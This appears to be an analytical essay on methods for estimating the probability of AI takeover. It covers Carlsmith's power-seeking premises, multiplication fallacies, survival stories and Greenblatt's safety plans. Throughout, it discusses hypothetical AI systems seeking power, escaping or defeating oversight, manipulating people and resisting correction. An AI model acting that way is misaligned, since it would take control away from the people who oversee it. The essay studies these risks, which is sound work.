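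They accept that scientists can estimate the risk from one kind of catastrophe nobody has witnessed, a huge asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises. If, say, each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts eight times rarer, then an impact a million times as powerful as one that happens every year should happen about once every 8⁶ years, or roughly 260,000 years. Scientists also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy it would take to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is trustworthy because the same physical laws apply to small and large rocks.

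Freitas-Groff in effect tried the same thing with AI. He took a database of incidents involving AI systems, fitted curves to the number of people harmed, and extended the curves to eight billion deaths. Very few incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. Depending on the curve, the estimated annual chance of eight billion deaths ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000. He called the exercise tenuous and gave it little weight. Even a thousand more incidents might not improve the estimate much, because a fatal error by a weak system may not have the same causes as a takeover by a strong one.

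Some people who are very worried about AI raise the same objection, but to argue that past cases understate the danger. One reader told Freitas-Groff that the differences between AI and his past cases were overwhelming, since a superintelligent system might strip the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machines corroding, a threat mammoths never faced. So the claim that AI is unlike anything before it isn't a reason to choose a low number over a high one.

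### Uniqueness by degrees

Doubts about giving probabilities to one-off events go back at least to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run many forecasting tournaments, usually replies that "uniqueness is a matter of degree", as Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* puts it. No country had left the euro when Greece came close in 2015, but a forecaster could still have started from past cases of failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

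Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and agree that the difference is one of degree, but they think AI lies much further along the scale than Greece did. Tetlock's work gives them some support. The first of his commandments is to avoid questions so unpredictable that even elaborate models do no better than chance. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) also wrote that their forecasting programme was never meant to assess extreme risks and needed questions that would resolve quickly. The success of reference classes in predicting missile launches is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the fate of humanity.

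Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no available class can justify choosing 4% over 1% or 15%. Past cases that fit badly are still useful, though, because a forecaster can spread belief across several classes. A sceptic might give 90% weight to the class of asteroids and bioweapons, where the average for extinction is 0.005%, and 10% to the class of inventions, where it is 3.9%. The combined figure is about 0.4%. To get down to one in a million, the sceptic would have to give inventions a weight of less than 1 in 39,000, which would require extraordinary confidence that they're irrelevant.

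The highest rate of extinction in any of Freitas-Groff's classes is 67%, so no weighting of them can produce Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Past survival is also evidence against very high rates. If each of nine categories of threatening invention had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to do the counting. The 99.99% figure could still be right, but the case for it has to come from very strong arguments about AI itself.

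Forecasters can use odds to work out how strong evidence must be to move a starting figure. A forecaster who starts with a 10% chance of losing control has odds of 1 to 9. Suppose some new evidence, such as a test in which AI systems resist correction, is three times as likely if humans go on to lose control as if they don't. The odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A forecaster who started at 1% would move only to about 3%. If the evidence were 100 times as likely, the first forecaster would end at about 92% and the second at about 50%. Moving from 10% to 99.99% takes evidence that is about 90,000 times as likely if humans lose control as if they don't.

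Good evidence can also lower a figure. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Freitas-Groff used, put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. He put it at 1 in 150 million for the present century, because astronomers have now tracked almost all the asteroids of that size that come near the Earth.

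## Multiplying the steps that lead to loss of control

A base rate gives a forecaster somewhere to start, but it contains no account of how AI would come to escape human control. Another approach begins with that account. The forecaster lists everything that would have to happen for humans to lose control, estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. For three steps, the rule is

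P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone builds an AI system capable of escaping, a 30% chance that such a system would try, and a 50% chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of an escape is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the disputes are about whether every step on a given list is necessary and whether anyone can estimate the later probabilities, which apply to worlds that already differ a lot from this one.

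### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the best-known list of this kind. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

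| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of every step so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
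| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five rows are enough to estimate whether humans keep control. On these figures, there is a 5.4% chance that AI systems permanently seize power from humanity by 2070. Given that APS systems become feasible, the chance is 5.4 divided by 65, or about 8.3%. Neither figure includes futures in which people hand over control gradually and willingly.

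Carlsmith found the third step especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers would also have decades to make progress and would be watching for systems that pretended to be safe.

The fourth probability is higher because it assumes the third step. If dangerous systems are both easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, somebody will probably use them. He gave a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false, mainly because smaller accidents might already have provoked a response, the systems might be too limited to do that much damage, and people have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. At the fifth step he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short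 of disempowering everyone. Still, he thought that a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

### How far the answer moves

Suppose a reader accepts all of this except the two figures of 40%. Raising both to 55% gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.097, or about 10%.

Lowering both steps to 25% gives about 2%. It would be hard to show that 40% is a better estimate than 25% or 55% for either step, yet moving both from 25% to 55% raises the result almost fivefold. A cut of ten percentage points has a larger effect on a premise with a lower probability. Cutting the last premise from 95% to 85% lowers the result by about a tenth, while cutting the third from 40% to 30% lowers it by a quarter.

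When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises.

Treating the first two premises as certain and changing nothing else would raise the total to 9.9%. A reader in 2026 might make that change because a 2021 forecast about whether capable AI agents would be feasible by 2070 now looks dated. The estimate for the third premise should probably rise as well, because if such systems arrive in the 2020s instead of the 2060s, people will have had much less time to learn how to make them safe. Someone who otherwise agreed with Carlsmith's reasoning should then end up above 9.9%.

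Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve of them, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and a software engineer. The median of their totals was 9.15%, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. The totals varied enormously, and a few reviewers gave none because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

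The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters (Carlsmith, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, 2023). They gave an overall probability of 1%. On the last three premises they gave 25%, 5% and 40%, where Carlsmith had given 65%, 40% and 95%, so they mainly disagreed with him about whether people could contain AI systems that had started to do damage. Their three figures multiply to 0.5%, so the whole chain should come to less than that, not 1%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a group's summary answers to separate questions don't have to multiply to its summary answer for the whole.

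### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump got through the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

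Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, used the episode in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate a mistake he thinks people make whenever they multiply a long list of steps. He suspected that Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 in the later stages, although a Trump who had won the first four would be a much stronger candidate. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for events they have only imagined. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. There may also be another way to reach the event that skips some of the stages.

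A hypothetical case shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard. If it's hard, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If it's easy, each has a 30% chance. Before any step has happened, each looks 60% likely, and multiplying those estimates gives 0.6⁴, or 13%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 33%. Each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 75%, 84% and 88% for the next three.

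Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That's a fair request, because one nomination is weak evidence against a method when events given a 2% chance should sometimes happen.

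### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made the same criticism of Carlsmith's report in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He pointed out that people who try to be reasonably uncertain about each step will end up near 1.6% with six steps and near 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that the format had produced it.

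Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by condensing his argument into three premises: that APS systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones cause a catastrophe. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate.

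Soares's own answers are a better test. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then chose figures for all six premises without much thought, the result was 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had partly fallen for the fallacy himself. But doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by only eight points, which is small compared with the gap between 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, so most of their disagreement is probably about AI rather than the number of steps.

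They disagreed, for example, about what would happen after a large but survivable disaster. Soares expected few such disasters, because he thought a system that could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage could usually kill everyone. He also expected people to ignore any warning they did get, as he thought they were ignoring Covid's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He thought this would lead to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares granted that such an event might have that effect but thought the event itself very unlikely.

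Carlsmith conceded part of the point. He was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because AI may tend to take over completely in worlds that suffer a trillion dollars of damage. Raising the figure from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

Carlsmith replied that multiplying several small probabilities is the right method when a prediction really does have many parts, such as that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the skill lies in choosing steps that match the structure of the problem. If one underlying factor, such as very rapid progress in AI, makes several steps more likely, it should be a step of its own. He also thought his three-premise version was about as short as the argument could get, since reasonable people can doubt each premise for separate reasons.

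Some forecasters defend multiplication because it corrects a different bias. One wrote in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. When they hear about a clash between two countries, they jump to the idea of war, and listing the steps in between usually lowers their estimate. But this forecaster had never used more than about four steps, and the method's success in geopolitics has been on questions that resolve soon.

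Rob Bensinger, a critic in the same discussion, objected that if a catastrophe is coming, a long and careful study shouldn't end up about 94% confident that it isn't. He allowed for exceptions, and his own example shows that they arise easily. If one ball is drawn from an urn holding equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, a careful person will be 94% confident beforehand that it won't be any given colour, including the colour that is drawn.

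### More than one route to disaster

A chain gives only a lower bound if the disaster can happen without some of its steps. Carlsmith acknowledged this, noting that a laboratory might release a power-seeking system by accident even though it didn't look attractive to use, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, and he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, they could at most double his total. He deliberately left out cases where people use obedient AI to disempower everyone else, which would add further risk.

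*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up many routes can mislead too. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But suppose all ten require an AI system that wants to seize power and is clever enough to succeed, and there is a 6% chance anyone will build one. The total then can't be more than 6%, however many routes are listed.

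The estimate also depends on whether the steps listed are those that lead to catastrophe or those that lead to safety. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. His framing leads to chains of things that have to go right, which have their own biases.

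### Bates's simulation

So far each step has had a single probability, but someone who says 40% may think anything from 10% to 80% is defensible. Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is about how including that doubt in a calculation changes the result. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at 15%.

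Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least somewhat expert. The questions were based on Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that someone would build human-level AI, and they separated AI systems out of control from systems that people had deliberately told to do something catastrophic. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, the same people gave an average of 23.2%, so dividing the question into steps lowered the figure only a little.

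Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked a random person's answer to the first question, another person's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. He took this method from a paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The risk came out below 3% in about half of the simulations and at 50% or more in about 5%. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the simulated odds. The ordinary mean was much higher, perhaps around 15%.

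Low risks are so common because high answers at later steps can't make up for one low answer. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. An unusually low answer therefore changes the product far more than an unusually high one. Bates concluded that people are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the experts' figures were almost ten times too high.

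### Why the mean matters for a decision

The first part of that conclusion can be right while the second is wrong. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and a person thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%, regardless of the other's. This gives nine equally likely combinations.

| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
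| **First step 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **First step 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The median of the nine results is 9%, and five of them are 9% or lower. Their mean is 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5. This person can truthfully say that the risk is probably 9% or less, even though their overall probability of disaster is 25%.

To see why, imagine 900 planets, with 100 in each of the nine positions. We would expect disaster to strike one planet in the top left group, five in the next, and so on up to 81 in the bottom right, for a total of 225, or 25% of the planets. Suppose the inhabitants of each planet can pay £20 for a precaution that would prevent a £100 loss if disaster struck. The precaution is worth buying at the mean risk of 25%, but not at the median risk of 9%. If the inhabitants of all 900 planets buy it, they spend £18,000 and avoid £22,500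 of expected losses. If they went by the median, they would turn it down and end up worse off on average.

The MTAIR project reached the same conclusion using Carlsmith's figures. As *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports, adding more and more uncertainty around each of his six probabilities lowered the median result from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed. The article explains this with a general formula for two uncertain quantities:

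E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

Here E stands for the mean, and the covariance, cov, measures how far *x* and *y* rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the uncertainty. The article also points out that the effect on the median reverses if the chain lists the steps needed for survival instead of the steps that lead to disaster. If survival needs six things to go right, adding uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so makes disaster look more likely. Since the same uncertainty can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, these shifts in the median don't reflect a change in the actual risk.

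Sandberg, Drexler and Ord asked how likely it is that humans are alone in the galaxy. If there are equal chances of ten billion other civilisations and of none, the average is five billion, but the chance of being alone is 50%. A wide spread of possibilities is therefore a reason to expect an empty galaxy, because their question depends on how often the number falls to zero. The probability of an AI catastrophe is instead the mean across the possibilities.

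### Mixing optimists with pessimists

The covariance also reveals a problem with picking each answer from a different person. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of three steps and an optimist gives 10% to each, their totals are 73% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. If a computer instead picks each answer independently at random from either person, each step averages 50% and the mean of the products is only 12.5%. Some of the resulting sets of answers pair the pessimist's view that AI will be nearly impossible to make safe with the optimist's view that it will be trivial to contain, though neither person believes both.

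Bates acknowledged that correlated answers break the method. He also warned that the results depend on how well a survey of people interested in AI risk reflects reality. Another limitation he noted is that his model includes only one advanced AI system, while containing the first such system may do little to help with the second.

Bates's advice on research is more useful than his 1.6% estimate. In the table of nine combinations, learning that the first step has a probability of 10% would lower the estimated risk from 25% to 5%, and learning that it is 90% would raise the estimate to 45%. Either result could justify a completely different policy. In Bates's survey, it was most valuable to learn whether people could contain a misaligned system once it began to gain power. The self-described experts gave such a system a 76% chance of disempowering humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents,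 and this question explained almost all of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and everyone else's.

### Combining the chain with other evidence

MTAIR also built Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model. Users can replace any of his probabilities and combine the result with broader arguments that don't depend on the six steps. One argument is that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one. Others are that predictions of catastrophe have often failed, and that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about. Users decide how to weight the chain against these arguments. If the chain gives 5% and the broader arguments lead to an estimate of 1%, giving the chain three times as much weight produces 4%, and weighting the two equally produces 3%.

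Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights and also criticized the chain of premises. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage in some kinds of takeover, such as one in which AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure without any visible disaster. The third premise can also be true when careful developers have built safe systems and reckless ones have built dangerous systems. Estimates for the fourth and fifth premises then depend on whether the safe systems could protect people from the dangerous ones, which makes it very hard to give a single figure for either premise.

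Katja Grace, a researcher who has run large surveys of AI experts, chose different steps altogether. In a 2023 talk meant to help people make their own guesses, she treated thinking as a resource, like petrol, and asked how much of it would go towards bad futures once AI could produce it on an industrial scale. She guessed that 28% of AI thinking would take place in agents, systems with goals of their own. She supposed that agents could spend half of that on their own goals and would gain control of 20% of the thinking done by other AI systems, and that half of all agents would have bad goals. The share of AI thinking that serves bad goals is then

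(0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.142, or about 14%.

This 14% is a share of thinking, not a probability of disaster. Grace wanted to know how often more thinking would go towards bad futures than good ones, which an average share doesn't show. When she replaced her single guesses with ranges, bad futures got more of the thinking in 27% of the resulting worlds. The spread does matter here, as it does with alien civilisations, because the question is how often one quantity exceeds another.

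She then lowered the 27% to about 18%, because AI systems with different bad goals might work against each other, and humans might keep most of the money and property even if machines did most of the thinking. Including other scenarios, she put the overall probability of doom at 19%, and said she might change it the next day. She also noted that many of the inputs depend on what people do. For example, fewer agents might end up with bad goals if researchers learned to see what is going on inside AI systems.

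## Adding up the ways humans could keep control

Carlsmith's premises list what has to go wrong. A forecaster can also list the ways humanity could survive and estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues do this with four survival stories, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up.

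### Four survival stories

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop anyone from building AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to such systems. In the alignment story, people build them, but the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some of the systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect those systems and switch them off.

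The main argument against a technical plateau is that AI keeps improving and attracts enormous amounts of money and talent. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems could speed up AI research itself. They think millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and the armed forces could be dangerous enough, even without superintelligence. Some sceptics reply that current methods won't produce real planning, or that developers will run out of human-written text for training. Cappelen and colleagues think these problems may matter more over decades than over millennia.

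A ban would need governments to agree that AI is an existential threat, give up its commercial benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But a small accident probably won't convince anyone, and a large one is less likely. The ban would also have to last, because Cappelen and colleagues are asking about survival over a few thousand years, and none of their precedents has held back a technology for nearly that long.

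AI systems could be aligned in this sense without being morally exemplary. They could simply be indifferent to humanity, perhaps because they care only about obscure mathematics. But indifferent systems would still want energy and computing power that humans also want, and might resist human attempts to control them. The safety that indifference provides also might not last. If a very intelligent system left for space without harming anyone, its makers would try to build another that stayed.

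Oversight depends on fallible safeguards, such as a human supervisor who might miss something or a shutdown switch that might not work, and small risks accumulate. If oversight has a constant 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it has about a 93% chance of lasting until 2100 but only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. If researchers instead cut the risk by a hundredth of its value every year, the chance of oversight lasting forever would be about 90%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that progress would be so smooth, because each new capability could bring a period in which the danger grows faster than the safeguards improve. Still, their case against oversight is much weaker when the question is only whether it lasts until 2100.

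### Surviving without staying in control

Only the oversight story guarantees that people can stop extremely powerful AI systems. The alignment story covers systems that obey people, but also systems that run the world's government and otherwise leave people to flourish. Neither plateau story includes extremely powerful AI, although weaker systems could still transform the economy.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction for several imaginary people. Each person states the chance that a story succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The strong optimist says 90% every time, the moderate optimist 50% and the pessimist 10%. The "alignment fan" gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, so this person's chance of destruction is

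0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

The "cultural plateau fan" gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The same figures also give the probability of each ending.

| Ending | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 9% | 25% | 18% | 28.5% | 9% |
| Alignment | 0.9% | 12.5% | 36% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
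| Oversight | 0.09% | 6.25% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |
| *Destruction, if extremely powerful AI exists* | *1%* | *25%* | *30%* | *72%* | *81%* |

The moderate optimist gives humanity a 93.75% chance of survival, but most of that comes from futures in which nobody builds extremely powerful AI. If somebody does build it, the chance of destruction is 25%. If machines rule in half of the alignment futures, the chance that humans control extremely powerful AI, given that it exists, is (6.25 + 6.25) ÷ 25, or 50%. A person can therefore have a P(doom) of about 6% and still think humans would have only an even chance of controlling such systems if they were built.

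Moderate disagreements about each story compound. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. A "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story between 5% and 25% ends up with a chance of destruction anywhere from 32% to 81%. (The paper puts the lower figure at 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

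### When the safeguards fail together

The moderate optimist's 6.25% is correct if each 50% is the chance that a story succeeds after the earlier ones have failed. It's more natural to estimate each story's chance separately, but those estimates can be multiplied only if the stories are independent, and they probably aren't. Fierce competition between companies or countries would make a ban harder to agree on, leave less time for alignment and tempt people to skimp on oversight. It would also increase spending on overcoming technical barriers.

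Suppose there is an even chance of fierce competition. With it, each of the four safeguards has a 20% chance of working, and without it, each has an 80% chance. Each still works half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now

(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) ÷ 2 = 0.206, or about 21%.

That is more than three times the 6.25% for independent safeguards, because each failure makes fierce competition more likely, and with it further failures. However, competition can't change the laws of nature, so it may not affect the chance of a technical plateau. If that chance stays at 50% and competition affects only the other three safeguards, the chance of disaster is 13%.

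Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge some of this overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and also harder to oversee.

Sometimes the failure of one safeguard makes another more likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one avoids real harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. But the example shows that the chance of every safeguard failing can also be lower than it would be if the safeguards were independent. If two safeguards each work half the time, and one always works when the other fails, the chance that both fail is zero.

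### A chain of things that have to go right

Cappelen and colleagues' stories are alternatives, so humanity needs only one of them to succeed. Other people estimate the chance of a good outcome by multiplying steps that all have to go right. One forum commenter, for instance, began with a chance of at least 99% that people go on preferring controllable AI and put at least a commonsense amount of effort into controlling it. The commenter then gave a 65% chance that no sudden change in AI makes this effort inadequate, and a 70% chance that human politics also turns out well:

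0.99 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.45, or about 45%.

Only the first two steps are about controlling AI, and together they give a 64% chance of keeping control. The 70% is about something else. The commenter also gave some weight to worlds where the problem is harder but people invest more and solve it anyway. If that extra effort rescued a third of the remaining 36%, the chance of keeping control would be about 76%. For both reasons, the commenter's estimates don't imply a 55% chance of disaster.

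The person who had asked for the estimate objected to the 65%, arguing that people can control AI only because it is still weaker than they are, and that the ease with which users got around GPT-4's safeguards showed how uncontrollable AI could become. The commenter replied that GPT-4 was easier to control than Tay, a much weaker chatbot Microsoft had released years earlier, and expected control methods to keep pace. The questioner thought the large leaps between generations of GPT pointed to sudden changes ahead. Their underlying disagreement was about whether control methods would fail gradually, giving people time to improve them, or all at once.

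The same person can get conflicting estimates by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to success and those of the steps to disaster. Suppose someone lists four things that all have to go right for humans to keep control and gives each a 70% chance. The product is 24%, which seems to leave a 76% chance of losing control. The next day, the same person lists four things that would all have to go wrong, gives each a 50% chance, and gets a 6% chance of losing control.

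Both lists are probably incomplete. If so, they show only that the chance of keeping control is at least 24% and the chance of losing it is at least 6%. The remaining 70% belongs to futures on neither list, such as those in which one precaution fails and people recover, or in which people gradually hand over control without any attack. A useful check is to write both chains for the same outcome, deadline and conditions, then decide how to divide the remainder. Dividing it equally here gives a 59% chance of keeping control. If the two chains had added up to more than 100%, at least one of their estimates would be too high.

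### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues argue that a focus on survival shifts the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk. People who reject a detailed story about AI destroying humanity as speculative must expect humanity to survive somehow, and their reasons may be just as speculative.

That's a good reply to anyone who thinks survival needs no explanation. But Carlsmith's list puts the burden of proof on those who are worried, and the two approaches can describe the same beliefs. Negating his six premises produces six survival stories, and his figures imply about a 95% chance that at least one of them comes true. Cappelen and colleagues note that negating each premise of a similar argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung also produces a survival story. Changing the framing can expose an unnoticed assumption, but it doesn't provide evidence about AI.

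Cappelen and colleagues also argue that optimists must be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk, such as 5%. If there's at most an 80% chance of a plateau, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. But giving each of the four stories a 53% chance also brings the risk just below 5%. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25%, so the format has the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in long chains of steps. Cappelen and colleagues allow that there may be other survival stories, but doubt that including them would justify strong optimism.

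Extreme pessimism is much harder to justify in this format. To reach Yampolskiy's 99.99%, a person who gives the four stories equal chances would have to put each at about 1 in 40,000, even assuming the earlier ones had failed.

### How the odds depend on effort

All the totals so far include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that, for choosing a safety strategy, the chance of doom given that strategy may be more relevant. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five plans that need different amounts of political will. The safety researcher Charbel Raphael put these risks in a table with a probability for each plan.

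| Plan | What people do | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and gain about ten years for safety work | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
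| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **38.15%** |

Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of the total. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 3.8 points, while moving them to Plan C would lower it by 2.5. The move to Plan C may still be the better target if it is much easier to achieve. Greenblatt concluded that people should focus mainly on Plans C and D.

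Charbel Raphael objected that Plan B neglects China, which could catch up while the United States slowed down to work on safety. At Charbel Raphael's request, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated that the risk under Plan B should be about 27%. This estimate helps test how much the objection matters, though it isn't independent evidence. Raising Plan B's risk to 27% adds only 1.4 points to the total but makes Plan B look more dangerous than Plan C, at 20%. Charbel Raphael pointed out that the objection affects Plans C and D too, so the order could change again.

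Greenblatt's figures cover only takeovers by misaligned AI. Charbel Raphael gave around a 40% chance to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and perhaps a 10% chance, after precautions, to a direct takeover by scheming AI.

Greenblatt and Lifland also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with four others. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040* argues that humans probably won't keep effective control if the present race continues, because the winner will probably have little lead and won't slow down alone. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates for several plans, assuming that each begins in early 2029. Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover with a verified international slowdown, 50% if the United States sabotages China's AI programme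 to gain time, 40% if the leading company uses up some of its lead, and 25% if the race continues.

Lifland's figures imply a 28% risk under the international slowdown, four times Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A. Some of the gap may come from how they define the plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe under its version of Plan A at roughly 15%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in his exact figures but was confident that the international slowdown was substantially better than the alternatives he scored. Avoiding a takeover is not enough for a good future, and he gives only a 42% chance of a great future under the slowdown.

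*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A happening between 3% and 15%. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as first thinking that "too many low probability things have to go right". He later decided that this reflected how hard the problem is. Thezvi replied that every future contains some unlikely events, though a good plan shouldn't rely on too many particular ones.

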